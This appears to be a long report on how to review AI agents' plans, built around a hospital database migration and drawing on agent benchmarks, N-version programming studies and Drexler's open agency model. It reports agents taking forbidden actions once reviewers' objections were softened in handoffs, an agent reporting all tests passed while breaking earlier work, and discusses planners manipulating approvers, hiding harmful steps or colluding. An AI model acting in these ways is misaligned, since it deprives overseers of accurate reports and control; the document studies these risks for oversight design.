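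In some of the self-checking designs, an agent that tried to finish received a message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had been run. The best version of this false message raised accuracy by 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench, where the best critic raised it by 6.6. Much of the critic's benefit on SWE-bench may therefore come from making the agent try again. But the false messages raised the cost by 48% to 76%, because they were sent for finished work as well as unfinished work, while the critic raised it by at most 4% on SWE-bench.

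The share of work that review and one attempt at repair will put right, after subtracting what they spoil, is

*w* × *h* × *r* − (1 − *w*) × *f* × *b*

where *w* is the share of work that is wrong, *h* is the share of wrong work the reviewer sends back, and *r* is the share of that work the agent then repairs. For sound work, *f* is the share the reviewer sends back and *b* is the share of those pieces that the agent breaks while trying to fix them.

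Suppose 45 of 100 pieces of work are wrong, about the same share as on Terminal-Bench. The lenient reviewer below has Claude Opus 5.5's error rates, and the strict one has GPT-6 Astra's. We assume the agent fixes 40% of the wrong work the reviewer sends back.

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pieces sent back | 10 | 27 |
| Sound pieces sent back | 4 | 32 |
| Wrong pieces repaired | 4 | 11 |
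| Net gain if the agent breaks 2% of sound pieces | 4 | 10 |
| Net gain if the agent breaks 40% of sound pieces | 2 | −2 |

The strict reviewer can barely tell correct work from incorrect work, yet with careful repairs it improves the work more than the lenient one. It also sends back 59 pieces instead of 14, so it requires far more rework. The 2% is about what Cuadron and Gupta measured when they falsely told two models mid-conversation that correct work had failed. The 40% is close to the share of unnecessary corrections that did harm in *PIVOT*.

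Mistaken objections matter more because the hospital's plans are usually sound. If 20 of 1,000 plans are flawed, the lenient reviewer sends back about 5 flawed plans and 76 sound ones. Even at the 2% rate, the planner repairs about two plans and breaks one or two. With the strict reviewer, it repairs 5 and breaks 11. The planner should therefore see evidence before it changes a plan in response to an AI reviewer's objection.

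### What to tell the agent

In another part of BOBA, the objection came from the hidden tests and was always right. After each failed request except the last, the agent learned only that verification had failed, and it had one attempt to repair its work before the next request. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. Early repairs helped because agents failed about twice as often on requests that built on broken code, and a repaired mistake no longer affected the next request. But the repairs also increased the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points.

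This is roughly the best that a bare rejection can do, because none of BOBA's AI reviewers was nearly as reliable as the hidden tests. The lenient ones would have missed at least three quarters of the mistakes. The strict ones would have raised constant false alarms, which reduce the gain. With GPT-5.6, 44 of 100 chains succeeded without messages and 60 with perfectly accurate ones. When the researchers also rejected one in ten correct requests, 58 succeeded, and when they rejected half of them, only 47 did.

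More specific messages worked better. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their mistakes after a bare rejection, but about 46% when the message named the failing tests. With bare rejections alone, the models needed about three rounds to repair as many, and after eight rounds more than 40% of the mistakes remained.

This probably explains much of the gap between the two experiments. Zhang and colleagues' critic returned the requirement the work hadn't met and the check that showed this, and the agent could often reproduce the failure itself. Reviewer strength can't explain the gap, because the critic was a cheap model and BOBA's reviewers included some of the strongest available. But the tasks and instructions also differed, so this explanation is unproven.

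Additional critics can help too. On Terminal-Bench, one critic design reached 62.7% accuracy with one critic and 65.8% with four, even though all four were the same model in separate sessions. The agent revised its work once, after receiving all their objections. Four successive rounds of review and repair did about as well (66.1%), but using four critics at once cost 19% less. Extra rounds can also do harm. A second round lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%, though it raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2%.

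### What a different model adds

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) asked reviewers only to list errors, with no repair afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Claude reviewed the pieces in new sessions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models reviewed them too. In the main comparison, the reviewers saw the finished piece but not the original request.

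A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). Of the 94 errors that the first Claude review missed, the second Claude review found 8 and GPT-5.4 found 29. The error correlation (phi) between Claude and GPT-5.4 is about 0.31, so they missed many of the same errors, but far from all.

This result could be due to GPT-5.4 being a slightly better reviewer, rather than to the use of a different model. Alone, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, compared with 56 for Claude's best review. If its strength is the reason, two GPT-5.4 reviews should do about as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference of 4.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so the mixed pair may have no advantage.

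To separate the two explanations, Song would have needed several equally strong models, some related to the model that wrote the work and some not. The weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the same conversation, so using a different model isn't enough to make the review better.

The data have serious problems as well:

- Song excluded one set of Claude self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check them against.
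- Song also excluded 14 failed sessions by the outside models, so the results describe only reviews that succeeded.
- A program decided whether a finding matched a planted error, partly by comparing keywords, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The answer key was in Korean, but 20 of the 30 reviews in the main Claude run were in English. The program may therefore have given Claude too little credit.
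- GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of its findings mentions the answer key, but it could have had access.

Claude's three runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. But even the worst mixed pair of runs found 44.7% of the errors, slightly more than the best pair of Claude runs, so a strong outside reviewer is still a sensible choice.

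Song's results give less support to the common advice to review in a fresh context. Claude's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct, was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation that had produced the work, where the reviewer could also see the request. The difference was not significant. A second review in the old conversation scored only 21.7%, significantly below the new session. Cuadron and Gupta likewise found that restarting an agent in a new conversation, without telling it that anything was wrong, didn't help it on the next request. A fresh context is easy to set up and keeps the planner's arguments away from the reviewer, but the hospital shouldn't expect much from it alone.

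Song's error types include gaps in how a piece of work recovers when something goes wrong, which resemble the hospital's problem. Claude found 19% of these gaps and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 7%. GPT-5.4 found the most, 34%, when it could also see the request. But these gaps were visible in the text, unlike the hospital's broken backup.

### Judging plans instead of code

There is much less evidence about AI reviewers of plans. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Goal-Plan-Action framework, which uses several specialised AI judges. One checks whether the plan suits the goal, another checks whether the agent followed the plan, and others check aspects such as tool choice. On records of 59 research tasks, the specialised judges together found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked (95%), while a single general judge found at most 154 (55%).

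Several judges have more chances to report an error than one does, and the 95% doesn't account for false alarms. Judging the plan was one of the harder jobs. The plan judge found 52.4% of the plan errors with hand-written instructions, and 76.2% after a program rewrote those instructions using examples. Those percentages match 11 and 16 out of 21, so the improvement may come from a handful of errors. The plan judge was also the least consistent when it scored the same record repeatedly, until further tuning of its instructions made it more consistent.

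These judges read records of finished tasks, so they could see what the plan had led to. A reviewer who must approve a plan before it is carried out has less evidence. The hospital could still borrow the idea of narrow questions, for example by asking one session only whether the plan meets the request and another only what each step assumes.

A flaw in a plan matters only if the agent acts on it. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) tested whether an agent followed a plan, using tasks in which it could usefully look up either of two pieces of information first. In one group of customer-service tasks, the agent looked up record A first in 91% of runs when the plan put A first, but in fewer than 1% when the plan put record B first. With no plan, it looked up A first in 85% of runs, so someone who measured the plan's influence by deleting it would wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered.

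Without a plan, agents' choice of record depended heavily on the order of the list. In a further experiment, reversing the list changed how often agents chose a given record by 63 to 98 percentage points. These were harmless lookups, so the results may not carry over to deletions. They suggest that an agent will follow a bad instruction in an approved plan, and that a reviewer can't predict what the agent will do in situations the plan doesn't cover. If the hospital's staff must test the fallback before the deletion, the plan should specify that sequence.

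Following a plan doesn't guarantee success, either. On complete tasks, the success rate of agents with a plan ranged from 19.4 percentage points lower to 8.3 points higher than that of agents without one, depending on the model, task type and plan. For the retail and airline tasks, every confidence interval for the difference included zero. A reviewer that checks only whether the agent followed its plan could therefore approve a failed task.

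### A trial restore as an external check

An external check gets its verdict from the world or from a formal procedure instead of from a reviewer's opinion. For the hospital, the most important one is the trial restore, which a script can carry out on a spare machine. (Programs that formally check whether a plan's steps fit together are another kind, which a later section covers.)

The hospital needs to run this check twice. Before the review, the script restores last night's backup so that reviewers know whether the fallback works at all. On Saturday, the agent closes the booking system and makes a new backup, and the script restores that one too. The old database is no longer changing, so the script can compare every appointment in it with the restored copy, including the patient, date and clinic. The agent may delete the old database only if every appointment matches and the booking software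 can open the restored copy.

An external check can also be wrong. In one BOBA chain, Claude Fable 5 had to add a single function to a project. Two of the project's tests were failing because they still expected a colon that earlier requests had removed from the output. The model put the colon back and reported that all 87 tests passed, but the change broke the work of two earlier requests. The tests were outdated, like the hospital's runbook. The backup job's success message could mislead a reviewer in a similar way. In their instructions, Zhang and colleagues warned their critic about weak checks that a wrong answer could also pass.

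Checks can also damage the work. In one of their runs, a message asked an agent to recheck a website. The agent tested the site by publishing sample content, left the content there, and failed the task. The hospital's restore should therefore run on a machine with no connection to the live booking system, and the AI reviewer should have read-only access to the live databases.

### The hospital's review, step by step

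With these precautions, the hospital could organise its review as follows:

1. The script runs the trial restore and saves its log where neither the planner nor the reviewer can edit it.
2. A strong model from a different company than the planner's opens a fresh session. It gets the original request, the plan, the restore log and read-only access to both databases, but not the planner's conversation.
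3. The reviewer works backwards from the deletion and lists what has to be true for each step to be safe. Only then does it see the planner's own list of assumptions.
4. For each item, the reviewer runs a check and attaches the output, or marks the item "unverified". A line in the runbook doesn't count as a check.
5. If a check fails, the planner receives the item and the output, and revises that part of the plan once. An objection without evidence goes to the database administrator, who decides whether to act on it.
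6. A new session reviews the whole revised plan, because a repair can break something that was right before.
7. The administrator reads the plan, the open items and the restore log before approving anything, and gives separate permission for the deletion after Saturday's restore.

With the hospital's original plan, the script fails at the first step, and its log clearly shows that the fallback won't work. The planner can't fix the backup by rewriting the plan, so the administrator postpones the move until the department has a backup that staff can restore. If the reviewer overlooks the log, the administrator still sees it.

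The expected loss from the deletion was five hours, so a restore that prevents nearly all of it is worth doing if it takes less staff time than that. Most of the hospital's other plans delete nothing, and for those the department could skip the restore and have the AI reviewer run quicker checks.

Besides trying the AI reviewer on seeded plans, the department should occasionally test the script on a deliberately damaged backup. If the script reports success, it has the same fault as the backup job.

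## Producing several versions and comparing them

So far, the hospital has had one planner and added reviewers. It could also ask several planners to plan the same move without seeing each other's work, and compare the results. Software engineers have tried this with programs since the 1970s and measured how often separately written versions fail together.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The system runs every version on each input, and a voter outputs the answer that most versions give. If one version out of three has a fault, the other two outvote it.

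Airlines and railways adopted a two-version form of the idea early. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Near Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results. Some advocates also expected to save money, since each version could be less reliable than a program used alone. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

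The expected benefit of comparing versions depends on the versions failing on different inputs. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are unrelated, at least two of three versions will fail on the same input about three times in a million.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the specification for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given size. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor.

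The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust. They counted a failure on a test if any of the program's 241 outputs was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. The published test statistic implies that if failures had been independent, only about 126 tests would have had two or more failures.

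About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible orders of the points. This oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their code differed, but the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

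Voting still made failures much rarer. Single versions failed about 700 times per million tests on average, and groups of three that voted failed about 40 times. If the same versions had failed independently, groups of three would have failed about once. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the groups' failure rate by a factor of about 40.

### The dispute over the experiment

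The strongest objections came from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the experiment a class project with a small problem, little testing and a "casual programming process". They said their own experiments, which followed a stricter process, had given different results.

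Knight and Leveson answered that the critics' experiment had counted faults but never tested whether the versions failed independently. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults doesn't show that the versions fail independently. The 200 tests were only an entry check, given after the students' own testing, and the programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. Professional experience didn't protect against shared faults either, as a student with more than ten years of it had made errors that coincided with those of a student with none.

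They also argued that the stricter process made the critics' versions less diverse. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the teams had fewer chances to make different design choices.

The best evidence for their position is a later NASA study of 20 versions, which also found that the versions did not fail independently, even though one of the critics had worked on it. It is less clear how much voting helped in that study. The failure rates in the reply suggest a thirtyfold improvement, but *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports an unbiased estimate of only fourfold.

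The critics were partly right about process. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment with a better specification and much more testing, in which 11 of 12 versions had no known faults at the end. With programs that good, a group of three rarely contains two faulty versions. But a single version is also likely to be sound, so voting has less to correct.

Bishop also gives a reason to think the anti-missile program makes the problem look worse than it is. The program often combines several conditions with "or", so the result is true if any one of them is true. A wrong value for one condition therefore has no visible effect unless all the others are false. Two versions with quite different errors will then fail on the same inputs, because those are the only inputs on which the errors can affect the result.

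The experiment shows that nobody can assume programs are independent just because their programmers never spoke to each other. It doesn't establish how much separately written programs overlap in general, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that it did.

### Why separate work leads to shared failures

As with the seeded flaws, the reason may be that some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this idea in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They measure the difficulty of each input *x* by θ(*x*), the share of programs that would fail on *x* out of all those that programmers might write for the job.

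Suppose the hospital has two programmers each write a program to copy its 10,000 appointment records. Half of the records are single appointments, and each program has a 1% chance of getting any one of them wrong. The other half are weekly appointments, for which the chance is 9%. Each program then gets 5% of the records wrong on average. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the records, or 25 records.

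But that calculation leaves out the difference between the two kinds of record. For any one record, the programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². This is 0.81% for a repeating appointment and 0.01% for a single one. The average is 0.41%, or 41 records.

The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance, which gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

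joint failure rate = (average θ)² + variance of θ

In the example, that is 0.25% + 0.16% = 0.41%. Because the variance can't be negative, under this model two programs fail together at least as often, on average, as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the record is probably a repeating appointment, so the other program's chance of failing rises from 5% to 8.2%.

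Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that people develop by different methods, for example in different programming languages or with different kinds of testing. Each method has its own difficulties, θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>, and a covariance replaces the variance:

joint failure rate = (average θ<sub>A</sub>) × (average θ<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>

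The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method B's error rates are the reverse of method A's, at 9% on single appointments and 1% on repeating ones. The probability that both programs fail on any given record is then 9% × 1%, or 0.09%.

| Methods | Product of the averages | Variance or covariance | Records that both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
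| A and A | 0.25% | +0.16% | 41 |
| A and B | 0.25% | −0.16% | 9 |

So two programs can in theory do better than independent ones, but this is hard to achieve if most of the work is easy. Suppose the hospital has another 40,000 records that no program ever gets wrong. Methods A and B still fail together on 9 records, but each now fails on only 1% of the 50,000, so we would expect 5 joint failures if they failed independently. The covariance is now positive even though the two methods have opposite weaknesses.

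Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that these difficulties can't be worked out for a new program, because that would require many versions of it. The results are also averages, so a particular pair of versions may do much better or worse. Using different methods usually helps, but it can make results worse. A method that is very different from the first may also be much less reliable, and for some patterns of difficulty, a majority vote among three programs built by different methods does worse than a vote among three built by the same method.

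### Coding agents repeat the experiment

N-version programming never became common, partly because paying several teams is expensive. AI agents have removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five agent systems running 23 models. Each model wrote the program from the original specification in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to the million-test run.

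| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 126 | 115 |
| Average failures, single version | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, three versions voting | About 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |

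(The last row comes from applying the voting formula to the published failure counts.)

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but their programs gained less from voting. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. The worst groups failed 419 times, far less often than the worst single version, which failed 10,469 times, but slightly more often than the average single version.

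That one bad version also makes voting look more useful than it was. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, and voting among them would have removed less than a third of those. Anyone who could recognise and discard the bad program would have gained most of the benefit without a vote.

The number 419 comes up so often because many versions failed the same 419 tests. The published averages are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions sharing these failures. If so, any group of three that includes at least two of the 18 would fail all 419 tests, and 31% of the possible groups include at least two.

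Nearly all of these failures come from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains the points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. The smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 8, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

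The acceptance tests had little chance of catching the mistake. An error that affects 419 inputs in a million shows up in 200 random tests only about 8% of the time.

Changing the programming language or the agent didn't prevent shared failures either. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of versions in different languages, leaving out versions that never failed. In 81 of 146 pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same tests. So did 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems (55%) and 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65%), so switching agents reduced the overlap only a little.

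Two other conditions led to a smaller group of failures, which Ron and colleagues blame on the specification. It leaves open which of two ways to measure an angle is correct. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not with the rounded comparisons it requires. Knight and Leveson had written that none of the shared faults they found came from ambiguity in the specification. The circle mistake supports their claim, because the specification clearly requires checking whether the points fit inside a circle. The angle failures show that 27 people can work from a specification without exposing every ambiguity in it.

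In other experiments, the specification mattered much more. In one that Bishop describes, for a nuclear reactor, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the individual mistakes but few of those that came from the shared specification. In another experiment, later tests found no design mistakes by the experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland, and every remaining fault came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements.

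### Twelve models on 224 problems

Both launch experiments used a single program, so their results could be specific to it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, and counted the others as reliable only if they passed every remaining test.

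An average solution was reliable 88% of the time. Voting raised this to 90% with three versions and 91% with five. To judge how good that is, they compared the gain with the gain that independent failures would have given:

share of the gain achieved = (voting − average single version) / (independent voting − average single version)

| Versions in the vote | All combinations | Same model | Different models |
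|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Five | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Using different models made the most difference. Using different programming languages helped a little (0.44 compared with 0.37 for one language), and using different prompts hardly helped. The low figures for a single model are a reason for caution about running one model several times and taking a vote. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes such a system, initially assumes that runs with different random seeds make independent errors, but also considers what happens if they don't.

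Even the best pair of models didn't beat the best single model. Combinations of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS were reliable 97% of the time, and GPT-OSS alone was reliable 98% of the time. Panels of AI judges often also failed to beat the best single judge.

These results differ from those for AI judges in one respect. Here, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, whereas in the studies of test questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Perhaps the weaker models all made the same simple programming errors, such as using a method that was too slow for large inputs. Nogueira and colleagues didn't test the largest models of 2026, so the pattern may not hold for them.

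They also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. They were supposed to work out how values on a grid connected, but they relied on totals such as the size of the grid instead of looking at the layout. The number of different symptoms is therefore a poor measure of the number of different mistakes. This matters when the hospital compares reviewers' comments, because three differently worded objections may all come from the same misunderstanding.

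### From programs to plans

Voting removes mistakes that only one version makes, but not those that most versions share. The outdated runbook could therefore mislead three planners as easily as it could mislead a panel of reviewers. Bishop calls this risk "high conformity to the wrong specification".

Plans also raise a problem that the anti-missile program didn't have, because there can be several good ones. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching the same stretch of track. A signalling program can safely stop either train, so two correct programs may disagree. If the system took a separate vote on each signal, it could end up with a combination that no program had proposed. For plans, the result can be worse than any disagreement. Suppose three planners make these choices for the hospital:

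| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the backup as a test first? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Delete the old database on Saturday? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Plan A doesn't need the test because it keeps the old database for a month. Plan B deletes the database only after the test succeeds. Both are safe, but a majority vote on each step produces plan C, which deletes the database without the test and could lose the appointments.

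A vote on whole plans wouldn't help either, since all three are different. The hospital also can't assume a plan is wrong because it differs from the others. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) had people mark plans against a reference solution, and these reviewers found correct plans that took a different approach. The benchmark therefore instructs its AI judges to object only to a real defect, such as a missing prerequisite or a step that relies on a result the agent won't have.

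The differences among the plans are more useful than the vote. An administrator who sees that plan B tests the backup and plan C doesn't will ask whether the test is necessary, and can find out by running a trial restore. The administrator also sees in plan A the alternative that the hospital's original plan left out.

Experience with software supports investigating disagreements instead of voting on them. When researchers compared three versions of the reactor program and examined all three after any discrepancy, they found 31 of 33 faults, according to Bishop. In two other experiments, researchers counted a fault as found only if the majority was right, and the totals were 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Voting misses the cases in which the one dissenting version is correct, but the programs also differed, so the procedure may explain only part of the gap.

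Reviewers can also run the same agent several times and use differences between the runs to decide which plans to check more closely. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs in which four models repeatedly attempted the same tasks. When a model's runs on a task followed at most two different sequences of actions, its answers were right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When they followed four or more, accuracy was 41% to 65%. The consistent runs were still wrong about one time in six. Harder tasks probably cause both the disagreement and the errors, but reviewers can still use the disagreement to decide which plans need more time.

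*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) measured how often separate rounds of scoring picked the same best action for an agent. Agreement was high both on easy tasks, where every action succeeded, and on hard tasks, where every action failed, so it was impossible to tell the two apart from agreement alone.

To get useful disagreement, the hospital should give its planners different sources of information as well as different models. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, it needs planners that don't all find the same things hard. One planner could read the runbook, while another works without it but can inspect the backup files and the storage system. The second planner can't repeat the outdated line, so it has to find out how a restore would work or list this as an open question. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on plans, and the second planner might miss something useful in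 the runbook. The hospital could first test the arrangement on its seeded flaws.

Three plans also take longer to read than one. The department could produce three versions only for the 12 plans a day that have an irreversible step, and have an AI system list how the versions differ in who does what, in which order and on what assumptions. The administrator would then read one plan in full and the list. The list should also include every irreversible step that all three plans share, and what that step depends on, because the administrator might otherwise overlook an assumption that all the planners made.

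## Dividing planning, checking and acting among modules

Three planners that each write a plan for the same move are redundant, because any one of them could do the job alone. The hospital could instead divide the job among modules, one to plan, one to check and one to act. A redundant system can still work when one part fails, but a modular system needs every part to work. If five modules in a row each work correctly 95% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, the chain succeeds 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%, of the time.

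A checking module has a different job from the planner, but it repeats some of the planner's work. When it decides whether the hospital's backup works, for example, it makes a judgement the planner has already made. If both rely on the same runbook and the runbook is wrong, the checker will probably repeat the planner's mistake.

### What a boundary can provide

Partway through a long session, a single agent may decide to delete an old database. If a separate module carries out deletions, the planner has to send it a written request, which a person or a program can inspect before the deletion happens.

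Each module also needs fewer permissions. The planner needs to read both databases but not to change them, and the module that copies records doesn't need permission to delete them. A planner that misunderstands its task can then write a bad plan but can't destroy anything by itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* considers division easiest to defend when the modules really differ, for example in their permissions, models, sensors or owners.

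Boundaries can also help staff locate a fault. If appointments arrive in the new database with the wrong dates, the department can compare what the planner specified with what the copying module did, and replace whichever was wrong. But a new version of one module can change how the whole system behaves, so *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls for retesting any agent after a software update.

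### What gets lost in a handoff

When one module passes work to another, the second usually sees only a summary. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reviewer's objection survives this handoff in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In their example, a reviewer notices that nobody has approved sending a security summary to an outside company. The handoff describes the approval as a formality. The executor, which can't see the original policy, acknowledges that the approval is missing but tries to send the security summary anyway.

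The main experiment had 1,296 runs, in all of which the reviewer had correctly identified the problem.

| What happened to the objection in the handoff | It no longer blocked the action | The executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left for someone else to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
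| Repeatedly described as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |

Sun and colleagues invented the tasks and designed the handoffs to put objections under pressure. Their executors also treated the handoff as authoritative and did not consider a caveat alone a reason to stop. The rates therefore show how an objection can lose its force, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

Sun and colleagues repaired a set of damaged handoffs by putting back a stop label, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero, or to 7.0% when they put back everything except the stop label. The hospital's handoff could read: "Stop: do not delete the old database. Condition: every appointment in the restored backup matches. Released by: the database administrator. Until then: keep the old database closed to changes."

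Agents leave other information out of the handoff because they don't know it matters. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes how observations that no single agent can interpret disappear this way, so the next agent can't combine them with its own. The hospital's planner might notice that every backup file is exactly the same size but leave this out because it seems unimportant. The paper recommends keeping the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Structured handoffs can also help. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) found that they helped all six models tested recover relevant evidence from a project's files.

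Dividing the work among modules can also leave none of them responsible for a step. The planner may leave testing the backup to the checker, while the checker treats the backup as already tested. And dividing the work cannot fix an incomplete request, because the same information is missing for every module.

### Drexler's case for separate roles

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) uses engineering design as an example to argue that even very capable AI systems could work as a set of limited services. People describe what they want, and one part of the system turns this into formal requirements. Another part proposes designs, and simulations test and score them. Drexler argues that a single all-purpose agent would have to do the same tasks, so putting them in one black box only hides them. Keeping them separate makes the work easier to follow and faults easier to isolate.

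Drexler's open agency model applies the same idea to planning, and gives each task a budget and a deadline. It is better suited to work that already takes many people and skills, such as building a factory, than to driving a car.

Drexler also explains how to reward an adviser, which matters for any planner whose plans need approval. Let *a* be the chance that people accept a plan and *v* its value if they carry it out. A planner rewarded for *a* × *v* can raise its score by making the plan more persuasive, but one rewarded for *v* alone gains nothing from persuasion. The hospital should therefore judge its planner by how the plans turn out, not by how many the administrator approves. Drexler warns that competition may favour manipulative systems anyway, because people may choose the advice they find most appealing.

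Critics of the open agency model doubt that separating the roles solves the problem of trusting a powerful AI system, because a planner capable of designing a complicated project might also be able to hide a harmful step from its evaluators. A single agent can also write out its plans, keep to a budget and wait for approval, so these protections may not require separate modules.

Another objection is that a system made of limited parts can still have stubborn goals. Companies and governments consist of people with narrow jobs, yet they can be very hard to redirect. The modules might also coordinate instead of checking each other.

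Choosing among proposals also gives the system little information about what people want. A choice among *n* plans conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, which is about 1.6 bits for three plans and 32 for four billion. A short comment such as "restore a backup first" can convey more, which is a reason to let reviewers send plans back with comments as well as choose among them.

Drexler replies that the structure makes imperfect safety methods work better and limits the damage when they fail, without having to make every module trustworthy. People give the system a new, bounded task each time, so they have more than one chance to set its goals. Drexler thinks deceptive collusion would need "peculiar and fragile preconditions", which designers could disrupt. He accepts that separate services reduce the problem of controlling AI without solving it, and that researchers still need to study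 when a system of services might start to behave like a single agent.

The more evaluators can check without relying on the planner, the less the planner's trustworthiness matters. A trial restore gives the same result whether the planner is honest, deceptive or mistaken. Drexler's reply about collusion covers only deliberate coordination, but Kohli's nine judges made many of the same mistakes without communicating. Disrupting collusion would not have prevented those mistakes.

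### When several agents do better than one

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the computing budgets. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In coordinated teams, a lead agent divided up the work and checked the results.

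| Task | One agent | Independent team | Coordinated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

(These are average success rates, with some of the independent teams' figures calculated from the published percentage changes.)

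The financial work divided naturally, since one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to happen in order. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A coordinated team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed to be done separately. The hospital's move is more like the Minecraft tasks, because each step depends on the one before.

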